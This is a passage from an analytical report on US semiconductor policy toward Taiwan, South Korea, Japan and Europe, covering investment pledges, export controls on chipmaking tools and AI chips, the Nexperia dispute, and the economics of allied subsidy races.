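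Seoul could offer more investment, but its companies have committed money and engineers at home, and TSMC's case suggests that Washington would then ask for more. A lawmaker in Seoul said in September that the United States was already pressing for more than the agreed sum, according to Yonhap's *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 bln* (2026).

In November the dispute spread to South Korea's own industrial policy. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) had opened an investigation in March into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. In its findings on South Korea, USTR criticises tax breaks, cheap loans from state banks and infrastructure for chip fabs, and cites the planned hub in the southwest. The proposed duty would add at most 2.5 percentage points to the 12.5% already charged on South Korean goods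 over forced labour rules, keeping the total within the agreed 15%, according to Yonhap's *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). But USTR could raise the total to 25% if talks fail. It will hold hearings from 25 January.

The duty would exempt chips, so other Korean exporters would bear it even though the dispute is partly about chips. South Korea's trade ministry replied that companies invest in response to demand and that it would keep its main industrial policies (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). On 29 November, President Lee Jae Myung defended the hub and argued that chip competition had become a contest between governments (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). Officials and companies met on 1 December to plan a response (Yonhap, 2026, *Govt, industry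 discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity*).

USTR's complaint about excess capacity is strange for memory in 2026, when customers cannot buy enough of it. South Korea exported almost $45 billion of chips in June 2026 alone, while its government's target for the whole of 2030 had been $200 billion. USTR's concern has some basis, because memory has gone from shortage to glut many times and the new fabs will open years from now. But the United States is subsidising memory fabs for the same future market, at a higher rate.

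### Japan: new fabs at home

Japan made about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s. American complaints led to an agreement in 1986 that set minimum prices and encouraged Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. In 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics because Japan had broken the agreement. Japan's share later fell to around 10%, for many reasons besides the agreement. By 2020 its companies could not make processors more advanced than about 40 nanometres.

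Japan's government has since spent heavily to recover. The Japanese finance ministry calculates that the country's chip support from fiscal 2021 to 2023 came to 0.71% of GDP, compared with 0.21% for the United States. In late 2024 the government promised at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) more for chips and AI by fiscal 2030.

The safer part of this money went to TSMC. Japan offered about ¥1.2 trillion ($8 billion), roughly 40% of the planned cost, for two fabs in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. Sony, Denso and Toyota own small stakes and need the chips. TSMC started building the first fab a year later than its first in Arizona, yet both began volume production in late 2024. The Kumamoto fab makes simpler chips, of 12 to 28 nanometres, and it also had experienced local suppliers and no dispute with building unions. In February 2026 TSMC told Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae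 that the second fab would make 3-nanometre chips instead of the 6-nanometre ones it had planned.

Rapidus, founded in 2022 by Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms, is a much riskier project. It is trying to start directly at 2 nanometres, using a process from the American company IBM, at a new fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. It made its first test transistors in July 2025 and plans volume production in 2027. It wants to make smaller batches quickly for customers with specialised designs, rather than compete with TSMC on volume.

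Japan's government planned to put about ¥2.9 trillion into Rapidus by March 2028. In February 2026, 32 private companies invested about ¥170 billion, roughly ¥1 for every ¥17 from the state. Companies that expected Rapidus to succeed would presumably want a larger share. The government is also funding a competitor, TSMC, whose Kumamoto plant will be able to supply Japanese customers with 3-nanometre chips. The main argument for Rapidus is that Japan, rather than TSMC, would control it, but that independence depends on IBM's technology and American machines.

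### The terms of Japan's $550 billion

Japan agreed in July 2025 to provide its $550 billion, and Washington cut the tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5% to 15%. A memorandum that September set out the terms. After consulting Japanese officials, a committee under the US commerce secretary proposes projects in fields such as chips, energy and shipbuilding, and the US president chooses among them by 19 January 2029. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. It may refuse, but the United States can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods and take a larger share of the income from other projects.

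Japan and the United States split a project's income equally until Japan has received an agreed sum meant to repay its investment with interest. After that, the United States takes 90%. It need not invest any cash, but it promises to help with land, permits and customers.

The equal split matters more than the 90% because it delays repayment so much. Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a power station at 4.5% interest, and the station earns $1.2 billion a year.

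| | Japan's yearly income | Time to repay Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Japan takes all the income | $1.2 billion | About 11 years |
| The countries split the income equally | $0.6 billion | About 31 years |

To repay Japan within 20 years under the equal split, the station would have to earn about 15% of its cost every year, instead of less than 8%. Many power stations do not earn that much. South Korea accepted the same split, but the two governments can adjust it if a project, like the station in this example, looks unlikely to repay South Korea within 20 years.

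Most of Japan's money will be loans and guarantees from state lenders, with only 1% or 2% in shares, according to Akazawa Ryosei, who negotiated the deal. This reduces the cost to Japan only if the projects make money. The first three projects, which Trump announced in February 2026, were worth $36 billion, including $33 billion for a gas-fired power complex in Ohio. As in South Korea's case, the money is going to electricity for data centres rather than to chip factories.

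### How the three compare

The GDP shares in the table are approximate and use 2025 figures. TSMC's projects overlap with Taiwan's pledge, so adding the amounts would count some of the money twice.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | $7.0 billion | $5.3 billion | None for a fab |
| National pledge | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | $350 billion | $550 billion |
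| Pledge as a share of GDP, without guarantees | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Who chooses the projects | The companies | The US president | The US president |
| Largest chip projects in the US | TSMC, $265 billion | Samsung, $37 billion | None on this scale |
| Chip capacity at home | Keeps the newest processes and most advanced production | Keeps nearly all its advanced memory production and plans four more fabs | Gains fabs from TSMC and Rapidus |

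Japan made the largest pledge but has given up no chip production, because it had little advanced production to give up. Taiwan has received the most from the CHIPS Act and is moving the most capacity. South Korea has kept its memory industry at home, and perhaps for that reason faces the most new demands.

### Insurance or extraction?

Supporters of these deals in all three countries describe them as insurance. Each country depends on the United States for defence against China or North Korea, and would suffer badly if the United States lost interest in defending it. Factories in Arizona or Texas also give governors, members of Congress and customers there a reason to want good relations with the investor's home country.

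Some evidence supports this view. In December 2025 the United States approved about $11 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, one of the largest packages ever. South Korea's agreement included American support for building nuclear-powered submarines, which Seoul had wanted for years. Japan has an American partner for Rapidus. All three kept access to the world's largest market for AI chips, and South Korea's chip exports to the United States in June 2026 were almost five times those of a year earlier.

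If allies make concessions in return for American protection, the terms should be clear and Washington should keep its promises. *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (The News International, 2026) quotes an official in Seoul who said that the submarine talks had stalled by September 2026 and that the countries' disputes were affecting one another, so security was not separate from the argument over chips. In February 2026, only days after Taiwan signed its trade agreement with Washington, Trump said that he was discussing arms sales to Taiwan with China's president, Xi Jinping.

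The United States has also demanded more since the allies agreed to invest, most clearly from South Korea. In January 2026 Trump threatened to restore the 25% tariff because South Korea's parliament was slow to pass a law for the investments. In June a senior American trade official told South Korea's trade minister that the United States deserved part of Samsung's and SK hynix's profits, according to an unnamed industry source in Lee's *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (2026). A Korean official confirmed the claim, but the American agencies did not respond. Trump later threatened to double tariffs unless South Korea joined the Alaskan gas project. Korean companies also remember September 2025, when American immigration officers detained more than 300 Korean workers at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia.

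The allies had made pledges in return for lower emergency-powers tariffs, but the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in February 2026. Replacement duties took effect on 24 July, according to *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026). Japan and South Korea still kept their pledges. Withdrawing would have put at risk their lower car tariffs, which rest on Section 232, a provision the ruling did not affect.

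Extraction describes the Japanese and Korean funds better than it describes Taiwan's deal. Japan and South Korea are lending money under threat of tariffs, for projects the US president picks, and giving the United States half the income from the start, which is hard to call ordinary investment. TSMC chooses its own sites, owns its fabs and keeps the profits, apart from any cash flow it must share under its CHIPS contract. It also receives a 35% tax credit. Taiwan's risk is strategic, because it may be giving up part of its importance to the United States for an unwritten promise of protection.

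The amounts paid so far are small, and South Korea's first payment was 0.7% of its pledge. A later US administration may want different projects or none. South Korean chips still enter the United States almost untaxed, and the proposed duty on the country's other goods stays within the agreed 15%. Seoul and Tokyo have strong reasons to pay slowly, and the limit of $20 billion a year on South Korea's payments lets Seoul do so without breaking its agreement.

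## How do US rules on China bind allied companies?

The United States pays Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC to build factories in America, and it limits what they may do in their factories in China. Each policy would be weaker without the other. The guardrails on the subsidies keep companies from spending the money they free up on new fabs in China. If Washington restricted only American companies, Chinese chipmakers would buy from Japanese, Dutch and Korean companies instead, and American companies would lose sales without China being slowed much.

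Only some allied companies receive US grants along with limits on their business in China. Samsung and TSMC receive large grants and accept conditions in return. ASML has no grant for a fab but faces limits on sales to China, one of its largest markets, although it also sells machines to the fabs that the US subsidises.

### Samsung and SK hynix in China

Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. SK hynix also owns a flash memory plant in Dalian, which it bought from Intel in a $9 billion deal. When the two companies signed their CHIPS contracts in December 2024, they accepted the act's guardrails, which limit growth at an advanced Chinese fab to 5% over ten years.

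The cap applies to wafers rather than chips. The owner of a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month may raise that only to 105,000, but a newer process that stores 50% more data on each wafer would increase memory output by 50% without any extra wafers. Under the guardrails alone, the Korean companies could have kept their Chinese plants competitive for years by upgrading them.

Upgrades also depend on US export controls, because they need new machines, many from American companies such as Lam Research. The Commerce Department's rules of October 2022 covered tools for making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and flash memory with 128 layers or more, and would have applied to the Korean plants. Commerce exempted them for a year. In October 2023 it made the exemption open-ended by treating the plants as "validated end users". This status, which dates from 2007, lets American exporters ship approved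 goods to a named factory without a licence for each shipment.

The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would end this arrangement, which it called a loophole, noting that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, which has a fab in Nanjing, lost the privilege at the end of the year. They now need one-year licences that limit quantities. The licences cover some equipment, but none for expanding the plants or upgrading their technology, as Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

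The annual licences are much stricter than the guardrails, and they apply whether or not a company has taken American money. They also carry a heavier penalty, because SK hynix cannot get the machines at all without a licence. If it broke the guardrails, it could lose its $458 million grant, which is small beside the tens of billions of dollars it invests.

US restrictions on chipmaking in China can undermine US efforts to attract new fabs. Solidigm dropped its New York fabs because licences for the Dalian plant stalled. SK hynix wanted to install equipment in an existing but empty cleanroom there. US officials regarded this as a possible expansion or upgrade and held up approval, according to Nam. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the administration for failing to clear the way for the investment, as Ma (2026) reported in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* for China's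 state-run Global Times, citing Reuters.

Ma quotes Chinese analysts who conclude that the export controls are cutting off money for the factories Washington wants. That is true of Solidigm's plan as the company presented it, but SK hynix could probably have paid for the fabs without Dalian, since it has pledged more than six times as much for new fabs in South Korea as Solidigm planned to spend in New York. The offer to build in New York looks partly like a bargaining position. The year-end deadline for the investment tax credit, which Wang (2026) stresses in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, also left little time to reach a deal. The credit might have been worth up to $15.8 billion to Solidigm.

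The guardrails are looser for older chips. Sutter and colleagues at the Congressional Research Service note that the CHIPS Act treats processors of 28 nanometres or older as legacy products, while China's industrial policy treats 28 nanometres as advanced and encourages foreign companies to produce there. Industry experts told them that a new generation of chipmaking reuses about 80% of the previous generation's technology. Foreign investment in 28-nanometre fabs could therefore help Chinese engineers learn to make more advanced chips.

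### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

Besides memory tools, the October 2022 rules covered equipment for making advanced processors at 16 nanometres or below. The US government would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs, and American citizens and residents now needed a licence to help them. American toolmakers lost sales and had to withdraw service engineers. Their competitors in Japan and the Netherlands did not, so the Biden administration spent the following months asking both governments for similar controls.

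Japan added chipmaking equipment to its export control list from July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China. From September 2023 it also required licences for the company's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch government judges licence applications by whether a sale would contribute to unwanted uses, create dependencies or cause the Netherlands to lose its technological lead.

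Washington could press its allies because US export law applies to many foreign products. The seller of a foreign machine needs a US licence if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for a sale to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product without American parts can also need a licence if a company made it with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, so the rule can cover nearly every advanced chip. The Commerce Department used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

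In October 2023 Commerce lowered the permitted share of American content to zero for some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs, so a single American component was enough to require a US licence. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted this restriction under its own licensing rules, which returned the formal decision to the Netherlands and let ASML apply in The Hague instead of Washington.

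Commerce made this bargain more explicit in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment but exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan did not get the exemption. The same package restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China from any country. Samsung had more to lose from this than SK hynix, which sold most of its output to Nvidia.

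### The MATCH Act

Congress may now go further. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act targets immersion machines, ASML's most capable deep ultraviolet type, which project light through a thin layer of water. It would also restrict servicing of machines already in China and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If the president signed the bill in late December, allies would have until about late May 2027.

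Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, that the bill would in effect stop ASML from selling new machines to China, under threat of US sanctions. China's share of ASML's sales reached 36% in 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were stocking up, and is now about a fifth. A fifth of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion would be about €6.5 billion a year. ASML would lose less than that while other chipmakers are short of machines and can buy some of those that China cannot.

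Supporters of the bill have good reasons for wanting it. SMIC, China's largest foundry, used immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times. American toolmakers already face the restrictions that the bill would extend to ASML, so they have a fair complaint that foreign competitors can keep serving Chinese customers. A ban on servicing would also affect fabs that China has already equipped, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

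The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding Dutch export controls. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill went far too far (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He had already lobbied in Washington in June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). He also said that European controls worked and that there was "no leakage".

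European support had limits. Elvis Nilsson (2026) reported in *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* that Sjoerdsma wanted to discuss how the EU should respond if Congress went ahead, but his colleagues thought it was too early. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told the ministers by video that the matter was now up to Congress.

According to Reiners, the bill had looked unlikely to pass until November 2026, when new reports of Nvidia chips reaching China illegally through Singapore strengthened supporters of tighter controls. Supporters have since tied it to the annual defence bill. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego says the proposal is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

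Even if the act passes, the White House would decide how strictly to enforce it. Reiners thinks Trump might hold back to protect his relations with Xi Jinping, but a later president could be stricter. ASML would have to plan without knowing whether the ban would apply. Reiners also expects China to retaliate against the Netherlands, partly to warn other countries. China has retaliated before, restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in July 2023, a few weeks before the Dutch controls took effect.

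### Who may buy AI chips?

Allies also need Washington's permission, or at least its tolerance, to buy accelerators. The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025, which would have split the EU, sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest allies | 18 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No national limit |
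| Middle group | Most other countries, including 17 EU members | About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia and others | Near-total ban |

Commerce limited each country in the middle group to 790 million points of total processing performance. That was enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each, or about 20,000 of its newer Blackwell chips, which score about 40,000. One of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", with 100,000 advanced processors, would have needed about five times Poland's allowance.

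Companies could get around the national limits by accepting security conditions. A company based in a middle-group country could apply for permission to install the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Cloud companies from the closest allies could obtain a general approval, but could then place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of those middle-group countries. The rule was meant to make smuggling harder and to keep the largest AI training centres in countries that Washington trusted.

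Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a cloud company could have expanded freely in Germany but not in Poland, which spends more of its income on defence than almost any other NATO member. European commissioners objected the day it was published. When the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

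On the same day, Commerce warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could violate US export controls. Huawei probably made them with American technology, so the foreign direct product rule applies. An ally that resented American quotas therefore could not safely turn to the main Chinese alternative.

Trump replaced the quotas with an effort to increase exports. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of American companies offer packages of chips, servers, data systems, AI models, security and applications. Commerce chooses the packages, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. For most allies this is better than a quota, but a country that buys a whole package would depend on American suppliers for every part of it, which fits badly with the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. Unlike the quotas,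 the packages are optional, and allies can buy only parts of them.

Commerce tightened the rules again in November 2026, after the smuggling reports, with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. The rule also sharply narrowed a fast track that foundries used for chip designers in third countries, in which approved packaging companies helped to vouch for a chip. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could lose orders as a result, as 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Commerce was trying to close a route through shell companies, but legitimate customers in Southeast Asia will also face slower approvals.

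### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company that was once part of NXP, makes the simplest kind of chip: diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents or less. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech, a Chinese company, has owned Nexperia since 2019.

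In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia was not listed, but on 29 September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods for the first time, giving itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, and then put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The government said it had found serious management failures and feared that technology and production would leave Europe. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably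 have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the US rules. The government denied acting under American pressure.

China banned exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October. Later that month Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Carmakers had little stock and could not change suppliers quickly, because they must test and approve even a cheap replacement part. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico, and Bosch put workers at a German plant on shorter hours.

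Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States then suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

Nexperia has in practice split in two. Its Chinese operation has found other sources of wafers and resumed work in Dongguan. The Dutch side is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines and suing Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion (*Evertiq's Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages (2026)*). Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

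On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court confirmed that the managers may look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Wingtech, which plans to appeal, says the fines could reach €300 million in total and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The managers argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls in several major countries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The US rule therefore still affects who can own a Dutch company, although the Dutch authorities had their own reasons to intervene.

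### Does Washington hold American companies to the same standard?

The United States allowed Nvidia to sell more to China while it was asking allies to sell less. The 2022 controls had blocked the company's best chips, and in April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker model designed for China. It reversed this in the summer. In December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, subject to the 25% chip tariff.

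Commerce approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than the EU's five planned gigafactories would hold combined. Senior Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

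Elvis Nilsson argues that the United States lacks credibility on keeping sensitive technology out of China. Her commentary compares the treatment of Nvidia with the pressure on ASML. SK hynix has a similar complaint, since its Dalian plant would make flash memory rather than AI processors.

Kessler responded by telling Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was true at the time, but partly because of Chinese restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing admitted the first H200s only in August, under case-by-case import licences, while encouraging its companies to use Chinese chips. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At $30,000 each,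 that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number Commerce had approved.

A better American argument is that chips and chipmaking machines have different effects. An H200 loses much of its value within a few years, and Washington can stop selling its successors. Supporters of the sales also say that selling H200s keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's. A lithography machine can produce chips for decades and helps China do without foreign suppliers. This is a sound reason to control machines more strictly than chips. But Chinese AI companies are short of computing power now, and an H200 adds to it as soon as it is running, whereas a new machine may take years to do so.

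The gap in treatment has narrowed since the smuggling reports. Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and no longer includes them in its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Supporters also want to add the MATCH Act and two other bills to the defence bill. Together, the three would tighten limits on China's use of American chips as well as allied machines. Allies would have less reason to complain if Congress passed all three, though the president could still decide how strictly to enforce the limits on ASML.

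## Can allies avoid a subsidy race?

Suppose a chipmaker will build a fab in one of two allied countries, and the fab would cost the same in either. Each government values hosting the fab at $4 billion, counting jobs, tax revenue and a safer supply of chips. If neither offers a subsidy, the company picks one country, which gains the full $4 billion.

But either government could secure the fab by offering $500 million, which would still leave it $3.5 billion ahead. The other would rather offer $600 million than lose the fab, and neither has a reason to stop until the offers come close to $4 billion. Economists call this a subsidy race. The winning government pays the company nearly as much as it values the fab. The company would have built the same fab without a subsidy, so taxpayers have lost almost $4 billion and got no additional chips.

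Suppose instead that the fab is spare capacity for emergencies. A half-idle fab loses money, so the company will build it only if somebody pays it $5 billion. In a shortage the fab would supply both countries, so it is worth $4 billion to each of them wherever it is built. Neither government would pay the $5 billion alone, but if they split it, each comes out $1.5 billion ahead.

| | Subsidy paid | Joint gain for the two governments |
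|---|---|---|
| Company builds anyway, no bidding | 0 | $4 billion |
| Company builds anyway, governments bid | Almost $4 billion | Almost nothing |
| Spare fab, each government waits for the other | 0 | 0, because there is no fab |
| Spare fab, governments share the cost | $5 billion | $3 billion |

Allies need a limit on subsidies when they are bidding for a fab that the company will build anyway, but they need a joint fund when they want a spare fab, because each would spend too little on its own. Most fabs combine the two cases. The host country gets the jobs and taxes, while other countries share some of the protection against supply disruptions, so a government can describe its subsidy as a service to its allies while bidding for the jobs.

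The spare fab also protects both countries only if the host shares its chips in an emergency. Allies have not always shared critical supplies. In March 2021 Italy, acting under EU export rules, blocked about 250,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine bound for Australia. Both the United States and the EU can already order chip factories to fill chosen customers' orders first.

### Does the race mainly help China?

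In early 2024 the economist Daniel Gros, of Bocconi University in Milan, argued in the Taipei Times that the West's uncoordinated subsidies were unnecessary and could mainly benefit China. He thinks no region can become self-sufficient, because the best fabs are in Asia, the most advanced machines come from Europe and the best software comes from the United States. By the time anyone copied the know-how behind one of these stages, the leaders would have moved on. Governments were spending most of their money on fabs, which he calls only the most visible stage.

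Gros argues that chips will probably get cheaper when all the subsidised fabs start producing, and that China buys the most. It imported over $400 billion of chips a year, against about €50 billion each for the EU and the United States. A 20% fall in prices would save China $80 billion a year and the EU and the United States about $11 billion each. China puts many of the chips into phones and other exports, so Western taxpayers would in effect be supporting Chinese manufacturers.

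A subsidised fab can lower chip prices only if it adds to the world's supply. If the company would have built it somewhere else, the subsidy wastes money but China gains nothing. If the company would not have built it at all, China gets cheaper chips, but the allies get the additional capacity outside Taiwan that they wanted. Gros's two complaints, that subsidies waste money and that they give China cheaper chips, therefore cannot both fully apply to the same fab.

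His 20% is also only an illustration, and it looks high. The SIA expected the CHIPS Act to raise the US share of world capacity in 2032 from 8% to 14%. If none of the added capacity replaced fabs elsewhere, world capacity would be about 7% higher. If buyers respond to price as strongly as ITIF assumes for computing equipment, prices would fall by about 6%, and China would save about $24 billion a year. European and Asian subsidies would increase those savings, but US export controls keep China from buying many of the most advanced chips, whose production received most of the American grants.

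As of late 2026, chip prices have risen, but they could still fall, since most of the subsidised fabs haven't opened yet.

The usual reply to Gros is that duplication makes supply chains more resilient. CSIS's *A World of Chips Acts* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10 trillion in its first year. If fabs in allied countries reduced that loss by 5%, or $500 billion, and the chance of war in any year were 1%, the fabs would be worth about $5 billion a year as insurance. The CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants total $30.7 billion, so even a small chance of war can justify substantial spending.

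But the value of duplicate capacity as insurance depends on what governments duplicate. Few of the new fabs will have spare capacity, because their owners plan to run them full. In a crisis, governments would have to redirect chips from phones to servers or weapons, which would help but wouldn't increase the total supply. A processor fab in Arizona also adds little protection while TSMC still has to package the processors in Taiwan.

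A subsidy race does the most harm when it moves a fab from one safe ally to another, because this does not spread the risk as moving a fab out of Taiwan does. This has happened less than the size of the subsidies suggests. TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Dresden and Kumamoto mostly make different chips for different customers. Germany raised its offer to Intel by almost half, but Intel's planned investment grew faster, so the subsidy fell from 40% of the cost to 33%.

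Tax credits look more like a race. South Korea raised its deduction for chip plants to 20% in 2025, and Congress raised the American credit to 35% later that year. Neither increase was clearly a response to the other, but a company choosing between the two countries can now ask each government for more. Only a handful of companies make leading-edge processors or high-bandwidth memory, and a dozen or more governments would like to host them, so the companies have more bargaining power.

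### The Trade and Technology Council

The United States and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of American cabinet members and European commissioners, in June 2021. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, they said they wanted to avoid a subsidy race in chips and the risk of crowding out private investment. At the time, the CHIPS Act was still in Congress, and the European Commission did not propose a European counterpart until five months later.

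In December 2022 the United States and the European Union made two administrative arrangements through their Trade and Technology Council. They agreed to tell each other about their public support for chipmakers and to share early warnings of supply chain problems, such as a sudden shortage of a material. The council later said the warning system had helped officials follow the gallium and germanium markets after China restricted exports of both metals in 2023.

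Exchanging subsidy data gives allies only limited protection against a subsidy race. A company negotiating with two governments can exaggerate what the other has offered, and a government that can check with its ally will not be misled. But if the rival offer is real, knowing its size only helps a government decide how much to bid. The arrangement did not limit what either side could spend, and during the same months Germany was raising its offer to Intel and the Commerce Department was negotiating with TSMC and Samsung.

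At its last ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council extended its two semiconductor arrangements for three years. One provides early warning of supply disruptions, and the other shares information on subsidies. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two sides have argued over chips through tariff negotiations. Officials can still share data, but without regular meetings, the ministers who can change subsidies no longer have to explain them to allies.

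### Chip 4 and the international fund

In 2022 the Biden administration proposed a similar forum with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which the press called "Chip 4". The four economies have most of what is needed to make an AI accelerator, except European lithography machines. Officials held a preliminary meeting that September, and senior officials met by video in February 2023. They mainly discussed an early-warning system like the one the United States had with the EU.

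South Korea was the most reluctant member. China and Hong Kong bought about 60% of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK hynix had tens of billions of dollars invested in Chinese plants. The Chinese government attacked the plan as an attempt to shut China out. Taiwan's status was another difficulty, because none of the other three governments recognises it as a state and a formal alliance would have provoked Beijing. The talks produced no published agreement, and Washington then settled chip matters with each of the other members separately.

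The four governments were also competing for the same fabs. Japan was paying TSMC to build in Kumamoto while the US Commerce Department was inviting it to apply for grants in Arizona. Taiwan would have preferred that TSMC keep its best processes at home. Taiwan would have lost the least from an agreement to limit subsidies, because it already had the factories, and Japan would have lost the most.

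In the January 2021 defence law that created the CHIPS programme, Congress set a more ambitious goal by directing the State Department to seek a common fund with allied governments. The department was to use American money to secure commitments from them, including openness about subsidies to chipmakers and common policies towards countries that would not join. This is close to the agreement needed in the example.

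The CHIPS Act then provided $500 million over five years, less than 1% of its $52.7 billion, for an International Technology Security and Innovation Fund that also had to cover secure telecommunications. This did not lead to a common fund with allies. The State Department instead used its share for its own projects, such as paying the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to review the chip industries of Costa Rica, Panama, Vietnam, the Philippines and others. These countries could take over some of the assembly, testing and packaging that companies now do in China. That is useful friend-shoring, but it does little to limit a subsidy race, because countries hoping for a test plant could not have outbid Germany for a fab.

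### What can trade law stop?

World Trade Organization rules allow factory subsidies such as the investment tax credit and the CHIPS grants unless another government shows that they harmed its trade, for example by taking sales from its producers or depressing prices. Losing a factory to a higher bidder does not count as such harm, because the rules cover sales of goods and not the location of investment. Any lost sales would come years later, once the factory was running.

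A government may also charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that cancels out the subsidy on an imported product. In 2003 the United States put a duty of about 44% on memory chips from the Korean company Hynix, because banks under government influence had rescued it, and the EU charged about 35%. Hynix is now SK hynix, which has a CHIPS Act grant. But a countervailing duty protects only the market of the country that imposes it, so an EU duty would not help a European chipmaker that loses customers in Asia to a subsidised fab in Arizona.

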